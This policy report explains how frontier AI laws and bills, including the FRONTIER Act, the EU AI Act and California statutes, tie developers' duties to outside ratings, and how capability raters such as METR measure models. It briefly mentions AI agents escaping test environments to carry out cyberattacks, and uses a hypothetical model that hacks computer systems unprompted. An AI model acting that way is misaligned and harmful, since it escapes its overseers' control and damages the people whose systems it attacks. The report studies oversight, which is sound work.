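# Legal thresholds for frontier AI that depend on outside ratings

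## What it means for a legal duty to depend on an outside rating

Some laws and bills on frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, use an outside rating to determine when a developer's duties begin, tighten or end. An outside rating is a grade, score or finding from a rater, a body other than the developer or the legislature that tests a model or inspects the company that built it. The trigger is the provision that attaches a legal consequence to the rating.

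The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would have the Department of Commerce license private assessors called independent verification organizations (IVOs) and would require each of the largest developers to retain one. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. Such a risk is roughly a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. After a referral, the Secretary may issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lapses after 45 days at the latest. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold and decide it, after which a final order can replace the provisional one for 90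 days. Renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. Violating an order could cost the company up to $10 million a day.

The bill gives the Secretary no deadline for answering the referral, and the Secretary may decline to act on it.

The bill is not law, and its text is still changing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Rep. Lori Trahan was revising it and that her Republican co-author, Rep. Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. By early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted the revised version among three serious frontier bills in Congress, all of which combine an evaluation regime with government power to block dangerous models. The periods above come from the July text.

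### From a model's behaviour to its investors' reaction

A legal duty that depends on an outside rating involves six steps. A model behaves in a certain way or gains the capability to do so. Someone measures that behavior or capability, and a rater turns the measurements into a rating. The legal trigger applies to the rating, and a legal consequence follows, such as an order. The developer and its investors then respond.

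Suppose that after an update, a model starts breaking into computer systems without being told to. The IVO runs it in a simulated network, counts how often this happens, and concludes that the developer's safeguards no longer suffice and that the danger is imminent. Because of that conclusion, the IVO must refer the matter, and the Secretary suspends the model. The developer may then rebuild the safeguards, train its next model to behave well on that test, or look for a more lenient IVO. Its investors revalue the company, which changes how much money is available for the next model.

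Each link in the chain can fail on its own. A test can miss a capability that appears only when users give the model better tools. A rater can notice that capability but hold the finding back for the next scheduled report. If the measurement is wrong, the law can also suspend a harmless model or leave a dangerous one running, even when every later step works exactly as the legislature intended.

### Where the threshold comes from, and who acts on it

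A trigger needs a threshold, the value at which it takes effect. Legislators can set the threshold as a fixed quantity in the law. The U.S. House of Representatives bill classifies a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, and "very large" if it has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending.

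A law can also rely on the developer's own rating. The bill requires large developers to publish a safety framework that identifies the risk thresholds they use, and to assess their models against those thresholds. Or a law can rely on an outside rating, as the bill does when it requires very large developers to retain an IVO. One statute can combine all of these approaches, and self-rating and outside rating are not fully separate, since the company hires the IVO and the IVO judges the company's own framework.

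How much the parties can dispute depends on the source of the measurement. If a duty depends on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, they can dispute little except the count. A developer's own rating is easy to obtain and well informed, but the developer has an obvious reason to rate its model just below the threshold. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, surveyed 166 experts on 98 statements. The respondents generally agreed that external actors should be able to verify a threshold, and that companies may underestimate risk, intentionally or not, to stay below one. An outside rating addresses that concern but introduces a new party with interests of its own.

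Some triggers are automatic, so the duty arises when the rating crosses the threshold, without any official's decision. Others only inform an official's decision. The referral to the Secretary is advisory, and so is the route in the EU's AI Act by which an alert from a scientific panel can lead the European Commission to class a model as posing systemic risk. A single bill can use both kinds. When an IVO's report recommends corrections, the July text gives the developer 14 days to say in writing what it will do, and the IVO seven more days to say whether that is adequate. Those duties arise without government action. Only the severe consequence, an emergency order, requires the Secretary's decision. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes that order as the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic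 risk.

An official who decides whether a rating triggers the duty can catch a mistaken rating, but can also stall or give in to lobbying. An automatic trigger removes both possibilities, and it gives the parties affected more reason to contest the rating itself.

The effect of such a duty also depends on whether the rater assesses capability or risk. A capability rating measures what a model can do regardless of its safeguards, while a risk rating measures expected harm, which also depends on safeguards, security and use. If a developer adds a filter that reliably blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, the model's capability rating stays the same, but its risk rating should fall. Executive Order 14110, which the US government issued in 2023 and has since rescinded, was based on capability. A model with dangerous abilities met its definition even if the developer shipped it with protections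 against misuse. The FRONTIER Act's IVO gives a risk rating.

So a trigger that depends on risk can reward good safeguards, which a pure capability trigger cannot. But it asks far more of the rater. Under the July text mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and that is a cost-benefit judgement about rare events. Experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues named the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk as one of the obstacles to setting thresholds at all. (Usage in this field is unsettled. The survey defined a "capability threshold" by capabilities together with adequate mitigations, and kept "red line" for capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of mitigations.)

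### Why legislators hand the judgement to someone else

Legislators could avoid most of this by sticking to numbers anyone can count. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that compute is attractive because regulators can measure and verify it, and developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether a law will cover them. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and definitions that stack proxies tend to drift from their purpose. As algorithms improve, developers can build strong models with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed disagreed about much else concerning compute, but they widely agreed that it should not decide on its own whether a system's risk is unacceptable.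 The July bill lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, although better algorithms would call for a lower one.

California's legislature ran into the same difficulty in 2024 with SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor later vetoed. According to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, the May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as a 2024 model of that size. The second test would have covered cheaper models as they reached that level of performance, but it would also have raised the questions of which benchmarks count and who runs them. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the test and added a training-cost floor of $100 million, which narrowed the bill's coverage.

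A legislature can avoid this problem by stating the goal and delegating the measurement to a body that can revise the method. It usually chooses an agency, which can change a regulation faster than a legislature can amend a statute and can build more technical expertise. But agencies still know much less than the developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes systemic opacity in the industry and information deficits on safety practices and testing before release. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and says governments should be able to replace the metric, as well as the number, when the metric stops working. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by an author from the nonprofit Fathom, says more bluntly that overseers rely almost entirely on what developers choose to tell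 them.

The July bill therefore gives a private rater, the IVO, a legal right of access to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices keep changing. Fathom (2026) adds that competing verifiers can improve their methods without a change to the statute. Fathom developed the IVO model and campaigns for it, so its confidence is weak evidence, and no licensed IVO has yet rated a frontier developer under the bill. Even so, Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's new body for superintelligence, the "SI Force", set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external auditors.

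### Credit ratings, the older case

Financial regulators began tying legal duties to outside ratings decades ago, so there is a long record of the effects. A credit rating is a judgement of how likely a bond's borrower is to repay. The best-known scale runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB and lower grades, with pluses and minuses between them. Bonds in the BBB range or above are called "investment grade", and those below it are called "speculative" or "junk".

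*A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, traces how credit ratings acquired legal force. John Moody published the first publicly available bond ratings in 1909, in manuals he sold to investors. In 1936 the US Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, created a simple automatic trigger by prohibiting banks from buying bonds that the recognised manuals rated below investment grade. Insurance regulators followed, and then pension fund regulators.

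In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted brokers with riskier bonds to hold more capital as a cushion against losses, and it used ratings to measure the risk. It worried that a bogus agency might sell AAA grades to anyone, so it designated three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, whose ratings would count. Since the early 1970s, the agencies have charged the borrowers that issue bonds instead of the investors who buy them, and a borrower that dislikes one agency's grade can go to another.

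Credit rating agencies closely resemble the IVO in two ways. In both cases, the government decides whose ratings count, and the party being assessed hires the assessor. The resemblance is weaker in other respects. Bonds default often enough for investors to check an agency's grades against outcomes, but ratings of catastrophic risk have almost no such record, and an AI system may change with its next software update. Evidence from finance therefore applies to AI rules by analogy. The analogy is strongest for incentives and the design of the rule, and much weaker for the accuracy of the ratings.

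### Delay, pro-cyclicality and the cliff effect

Rating delay is the time between a change in a system's behaviour or capability and the legal effect of a rating that reflects it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an IVO must report at least every six months. If a model gains a dangerous ability the day after a report and nobody notices, nearly six months can pass before the next report, and the referral and the Secretary's deliberation add to the delay. The bill does require an extra report within seven days when an earlier finding stops being valid, but the seven days start when the IVO determines this, which may be long after the change. Fathom itself asks for government tools that work earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent.

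A rule is pro-cyclical if it amplifies a boom or a slump. Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, according to the Mercatus Center, US banks had to hold capital of 1.6 percent against privately issued mortgage securities rated AA or better and 4 percent against lower-rated ones. With $4 million of capital, a bank could hold $250 million of the highly rated securities or $100 million of the lower-rated ones. Generous ratings in good times let banks buy more, which feeds the boom. When agencies downgrade many securities at once, banks need more capital just when it is hardest to raise, so they sell securities.

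A cliff effect is a large legal or financial consequence of a small change in rating across a threshold. A bond that drops one notch, from BBB minus to BB plus, is only slightly more likely to default, but under the 1936 rule a bank may no longer buy it. The threshold also had effects when no rating changed. When regulators extended the rule to savings institutions in 1989, those institutions had to sell substantial holdings of junk bonds, and the Mercatus Center blames the sales for a major slump in that market.

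A sharp legal threshold on its own mostly hurts those rated close to it. Its effect becomes pro-cyclical when many ratings cross it together. Delay makes that more likely, because raters who have ignored a deterioration for months tend to downgrade all at once. More frequent ratings would reduce the delay but cause more crossings, some of them due only to noise in the tests.

Three questions remain open for AI. The first is whether legal triggers that rest on outside ratings lag behind what AI systems do, and by how much. The dates of AI tests, reports and releases provide direct evidence on this. The second is whether such triggers would amplify booms and slumps in AI deployment and investment. No AI rule of this kind has yet been through both a boom and a slump, so the answer has to rely on evidence from finance. The third is which features of a trigger reduce one of these faults without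 making the other worse.

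## Which laws and bills let an outside assessment trigger a duty

Few AI rules let an outside rating change a developer's duties without an official's decision. Most use compute and money to define which developers they cover, and involve outside raters later, usually as advisers.

The rules below all concern AI, so this section does not rely on the analogy with finance. But most of them are new or unfinished, and their texts show what they permit and require but little about how officials will use them.

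### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 55, they must evaluate those models (including by simulated attack), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

A model usually enters this class because of its training compute, and no outside rater takes part in the process. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument.

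The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. Annex XIII lists the factors it should weigh: the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

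Under the EU AI Act, the Commission may start a designation on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the Act's enforcement. Article 90 allows the panel to send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel has to give its reasons and describe the facts. "Reason to suspect" is a much lower bar than the finding of imminent catastrophic risk that the FRONTIER Act requires from an IVO. The low bar is easier to defend here because an alert has little force of its own. It allows the Commission to use its powers to request documents and evaluate the model, but the Act sets no deadline for a decision, and the developer's duties don't change until the Commission designates the model.

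A developer that wants its model removed from the class must wait at least six months after the designation to request a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again. For example, if the Commission designates a model in January and the developer installs much better safeguards in February, the developer can't request a reassessment until July. Even then its case may be weak, because the criteria in Annex XIII mostly describe size, capability and reach, and safeguards don't change those. In this report's terms, designation is therefore largely a capability rating.

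EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations in 2023, and whether to update it is now in dispute. Supporters of raising it argue that as budgets grow and training runs get larger, the threshold no longer separates the most capable models from the rest, so developers of fairly ordinary ones take on duties meant for a few. Opponents argue that better algorithms allow dangerous models to be trained with fewer operations, so a higher threshold would exempt the ordinary models but also miss more of the dangerous ones.

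Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can raise or lower the number or add benchmarks. It would do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or within six if either asks for more time. The Commission's power of designation makes the dispute less urgent, since it can already bring in a dangerous model below the threshold and exempt a harmless one above it, though it has to decide case by case.

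The FRONTIER Act and California's main frontier law set a training compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's presumption but would not count as a frontier model under either American measure.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would give outside raters a much larger role. It sets a developer's tier by training compute, revenue and AI spending. It uses no capability test, although *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described it as setting obligations according to what a system can do. The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross 10²⁶ operations by continuing to train an older model. Revenue and spending count over the preceding 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month.

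Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. A large developer must also hire a third party every year to audit whether it has followed its own safety framework, and publish a redacted version of the audit within 30 days. A bad audit has no automatic consequence, but the developer is legally required to follow its framework, so the audit can give the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

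A very large developer also needs an IVO, which has a broader task than the auditor. The IVO must assess whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, even if the developer follows them exactly. It must also look at models that the developer uses only internally.

#### What an IVO's finding sets off

An ordinary negative finding mostly creates reporting duties. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the main findings, and the IVO's opinion of its corrective plan, to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would license the IVOs. A developer that misses these steps can face penalties, but the July text attaches no penalty to an IVO's opinion that the corrective plan is inadequate. It leaves regulations to define the "circumstances mandating corrective action", and it isn't clear whether the phrase refers to action by the developer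 or by the IVO.

An IVO's finding of imminent catastrophic risk leads to the 72-hour referral, which gives the government a reason to begin its own assessment. The referral is neither necessary nor sufficient for an emergency order. The Secretary can act without one, including against smaller frontier developers that have no IVO. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too imminent to wait. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. If the Secretary has published methods for making such findings, the department must apply them to the case and attach the result.

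The dates in an invented case show how the periods fit together:

- On 1 March an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It refers the matter by 4 March.
- The Secretary takes six days and serves a provisional order on 10 March. That order would lapse on 24 April.
- The developer asks for a hearing on 20 March, the last day it can. The Secretary must decide by 19 April.
- The Secretary issues a final order on 19 April. Without renewal, it lapses on 18 July.

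The model is then out of use for 130 days, a little over four months.

The Secretary must rescind an order early if the developer meets the conditions stated in it or the imminent danger has passed, and has 14 days to answer a developer's request. An order may stop short of a full suspension by covering only certain users, uses or channels of access, or by applying only while a named safeguard is missing. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also applies to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs.

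Courts can't review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. For up to 45 days, a developer that thinks the IVO got it wrong can otherwise appeal only to the department that issued the order. The Secretary can start another 45 days with a second provisional order only if the facts are materially different. Once there is a final order, the federal district court in Washington can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

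#### When the rules themselves fall out of date

The first regular report under the bill could arrive two years after enactment. This assumes that the Under Secretary takes the full 180 days allowed for writing the licensing rules and licenses an IVO immediately afterwards. Very large developers must retain an IVO within a year of the first licence granted to an IVO with capacity for the work, and the IVO then has up to six months to report.

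The Under Secretary must review the compute and money thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion. Any change takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule is published. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. But the thresholds can only go up, so if better algorithms made models dangerous at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the Under Secretary could report the danger but not lower the threshold to cover them. The emergency power wouldn't help, because it covers only frontier models as the bill defines them, whereas the EU's designation power avoids this gap.

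The bill handles outdated tests better than outdated thresholds. An applicant for an IVO licence must explain how its benchmarks and methods will keep pace with changes in frontier development. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence on finding that technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. The bill sets no schedule for checking whether methods are obsolete, so an IVO with obsolete methods could keep its legal authority until someone in the department looked into it. It also sets no period within which a developer must replace an IVO that has lost its licence.

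#### Where the bill stands

The bill grew out of a discussion draft that Reps. Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft required licensed auditors to check compliance every six months at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its auditing duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The July text has no such expiry clause. It also splits the work between the annual auditor, who checks compliance, and the IVO, which makes the broader judgement of adequacy.

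Obernolte introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports five original cosponsors. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

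Lau and colleagues relay a report that Rep. Trahan may now advance her rewrite without Obernolte. Her version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, however strict those duties were. Trahan's office said the July text targeted the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

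The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses. A sponsor would have to reintroduce H.R. 9925 under a new number, and it would go back to committee, so the rewrite matters more than the July text as a guide to what Congress might pass. Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats by Lau and colleagues' count, but they would still lack the 60 votes usually needed to end a Senate filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A stricter version would therefore probably need Republican votes, and the details of the IVO's powers could change again.

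### California's enacted laws

California has enacted more frontier AI law than Congress has, but it gives outside raters less power. Its main statute, SB 53 of 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks and assess their own models. They also send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law exempts the incident reports and risk assessments from public-records requests, and the Attorney General enforces its civil penalties.

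No outside rating starts, tightens or ends a duty under SB 53. Incidents can trigger a duty to report, but only if they are serious. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law covers incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Advocates of stricter rules want the law to cover events such as the 2026 cyberattacks by AI agents that had broken out of their test environments.

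*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to rules that may not work. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the law relies on them to design their safeguards and disclose the evidence, and lets the government check their claims. This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but it means that in California the legislature must still act before evidence leads to a new duty, which is about the slowest kind of trigger.

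#### SB 813 lost its liability shield and became law

In September 2026 California gave IVOs a legal status with SB 813. Older accounts of the bill can mislead because they may describe a trigger it no longer contains. In the March 2025 version, a private body designated by the Attorney General could certify a model, which gave the developer civil immunity for harms the model caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes another early version with weaker protection, in which a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and anyone the model injured would have to prove otherwise. The certifying body could also withdraw its certificate.

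Under either version, a private rating would have changed the developer's legal position without any official having to act. A developer would have had the protection while it held a certificate and lost it for injuries that occurred after decertification, even if the model had barely changed.

The legislature removed the shield from the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop application requirements for IVOs, criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending or removing them. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

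No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of building or running an AI system in California. Sen. McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. The shield has been reduced to a rule of evidence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The provision doesn't mention the audit's result, and a judge or jury decides how much weight to give the fact that it took place.

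The July text of the federal FRONTIER bill would give licensed IVOs, the bodies that issue the ratings, broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, with an exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. California's early drafts instead protected the company that received the good rating.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records it as Chapter 178 of that year's statutes, directly before SB 813. AB 1405 creates a state registry for auditors that check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Both laws regulate assessors, but neither makes any duty depend on their findings.

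### California's proposed shutdown power

Nine days later, Newsom asked for changes that would come closer to letting an outside assessment trigger a duty. Executive Order N-9-26, of 18 September, told two state agencies to recommend changes in the law by 16 November. According to CalMatters, he wanted external safety evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the frameworks that SB 53 requires, a way to shut down dangerous models, and wider incident reporting. Some of these ideas had been in the vetoed SB 1047. An executive order instructs agencies, so it created no new duties for developers, but it did speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405.

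He released the recommendations on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess the models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

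According to UA.News, state officials could then order an immediate shutdown if they had strong evidence that a model was about to cause a catastrophe, or that people might well lose control of it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes this as a power to use when a company refuses to contain its own system. The IVO's findings might supply the evidence, but an official would decide whether to order the shutdown.

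The proposed order resembles the federal one, but a developer could challenge it sooner. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could immediately ask a court for a temporary injunction, whereas the FRONTIER Act would keep most challenges out of court until a final order. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance. Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, which could let officials decide sooner after an event, even if no rater were involved.

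The panel suggested that the state might assign evaluators to companies, and proposed that the state be able to revoke an IVO's licence for lack of independence or expertise. These proposals are not yet binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and unless they move very quickly, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide whether to sign any that pass.

Federal law could still block part of the plan. The July FRONTIER text would prevent California from requiring frontier developers to undergo outside audits for catastrophic risk. Its effect on the shutdown power is less clear, because emergency shutdowns are not on its list of subjects that states couldn't regulate. Trahan's rewrite would override only weaker state laws, so it would be less likely to block either the audits or the shutdown power.

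### Illinois, Connecticut and the White House accord

Illinois (SB 315) and New York have laws similar to SB 53, according to CalMatters. Connecticut has an IVO pilot, which lets a state try private verification before attaching heavier consequences to the results.

At the federal level, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a bad audit triggers no legal duty. It could still matter, because companies that hire auditors now will already have test results and working relationships if a later law requires outside assessment.

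### The triggers side by side

| Rule and status | What sets its scope | Who assesses, and what counts | What follows, and how fast | Must an official decide? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute presumption (in force) | More than 10²⁵ training operations | The developer counts its own compute | Notice within two weeks; systemic-risk duties | Only on a claimed exception | The Commission accepts that the model is an exception |
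| EU AI Act, designation (in force) | Annex XIII: size, capability and reach | The scientific panel suspects a concrete EU-level risk, or that the model belongs in the class | The Commission may investigate and designate; no deadline in the Act | Yes | Reassessment, on request after six months at the earliest |
| FRONTIER Act, regular IVO report (bill) | Compute, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | The IVO finds safeguards inadequate | Developer replies in 14 days; IVO judges the reply in seven more | No, for the duty to reply | The exchange ends; the next report is due within six months |
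| FRONTIER Act, emergency order (bill) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, or the Secretary acts alone | Referral within 72 hours; no deadline for the Secretary | Yes | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable; earlier if the danger passes |
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer assesses itself | Published framework; incident reports, normally within 15 days | No | No exit linked to an outside rating |
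| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | Auditors that seek designation or registration | An IVO or other auditor, by its own methods | The audit may serve as evidence in a lawsuit | A court weighs it | No duty on developers to end |
| California recommendations (not binding) | Developers of advanced AI, in a future law | IVO findings or other compelling evidence of imminent danger | Immediate shutdown order | Yes | The danger passes, or a court suspends the order |
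| White House accord (voluntary) | The companies that signed | An external auditor | No legal consequence | No legal trigger | No legal duty to end |

Most binding and proposed duties on developers depend first on compute or money. The clearest exception is EU designation, where officials can weigh evidence about capability directly. Outside findings are mostly advisory. Only the regular IVO report under the FRONTIER Act would trigger a duty for a developer without an official acting first, and that duty is to reply.

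No rater can shut down a model on its own, so faster testing won't necessarily lead to faster restrictions. Neither the AI Act nor the July FRONTIER text sets a deadline for the official to respond to an alert or a referral, so even a prompt and accurate finding can go unanswered indefinitely.

The most abrupt automatic duties come from thresholds that don't depend on an outside rating. Once IVOs are available, a frontier developer that already meets the AI spending threshold would have 90 days to retain an IVO after its three-year revenue passes $5 billion, even if its models were no more dangerous than the month before.

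## How outside raters measure frontier models, and how uncertain the results are

A legislature that wanted to replace a compute or revenue threshold with an outside rating could choose from several existing ones, but they measure different things. METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests measure capabilities. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, two nonprofits, grade how well companies manage risk. The AI Assurance Levels, a proposal from January 2026, describe only how thorough an audit was. All of them come from work on AI, so the evidence about them doesn't depend on the analogy with credit ratings.

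### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known capability rating. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the rating, which is the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. People typically made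 about four attempts at each task, but for 29 percent of the tasks METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then gives the model a set of software tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve for the model's probability of success, p, on a task that takes a human t minutes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

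A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. If α is 3.6 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. At a success rate of 80 percent, the same model's horizon is only about 13 minutes. If a law referred to a model's "time horizon" without naming the success rate, interpretations of it could differ by a factor of about five.

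The 50 percent in a 50 percent horizon is also an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon falls between 90 minutes and three hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks in that range, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a model whose horizon is below a legal threshold may still reliably do some tasks longer than the threshold, and those could include the dangerous ones.

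### An index of benchmarks and a simulated attack

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method behind many school exams, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. If one model has taken only easy benchmarks and another only hard ones, the index can place both on a single scale by using the results of models that took both kinds. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index has no outside anchor, such as human working time, so its scores are harder to interpret. A score has meaning mainly in comparison with other models, whereas a legislator can picture a task that takes 24 hours. A legal threshold on the index would amount to "as good as model X", much like the test that California's legislature dropped from SB 1047.

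Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a true interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same improvement. In METR's data, for example, Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This is a serious problem for measuring how fast AI is improving. It matters less for a legal threshold, which only requires that the rating rank models correctly and that the legislature have a good reason for where it draws the line.

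The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack, such as breaking into one machine, stealing passwords and using them to reach the next. The institute can count the steps a model completes or the attempts that reach the final target. These counts measure something closer to a harm that a law might name than a general time horizon does, but they cover only one kind of harm, and a range without active defenders is easier to attack than a well-guarded network.

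Long attacks are expensive to run, so a rater may make only a few attempts. If a model completed the attack in three attempts out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 7 to 65 percent. That result would not reliably show whether the model was above or below a legal threshold of 50 percent.

### Grades for companies and for audits

SaferAI rates what companies promise to do about risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that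 copied the best commitment among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

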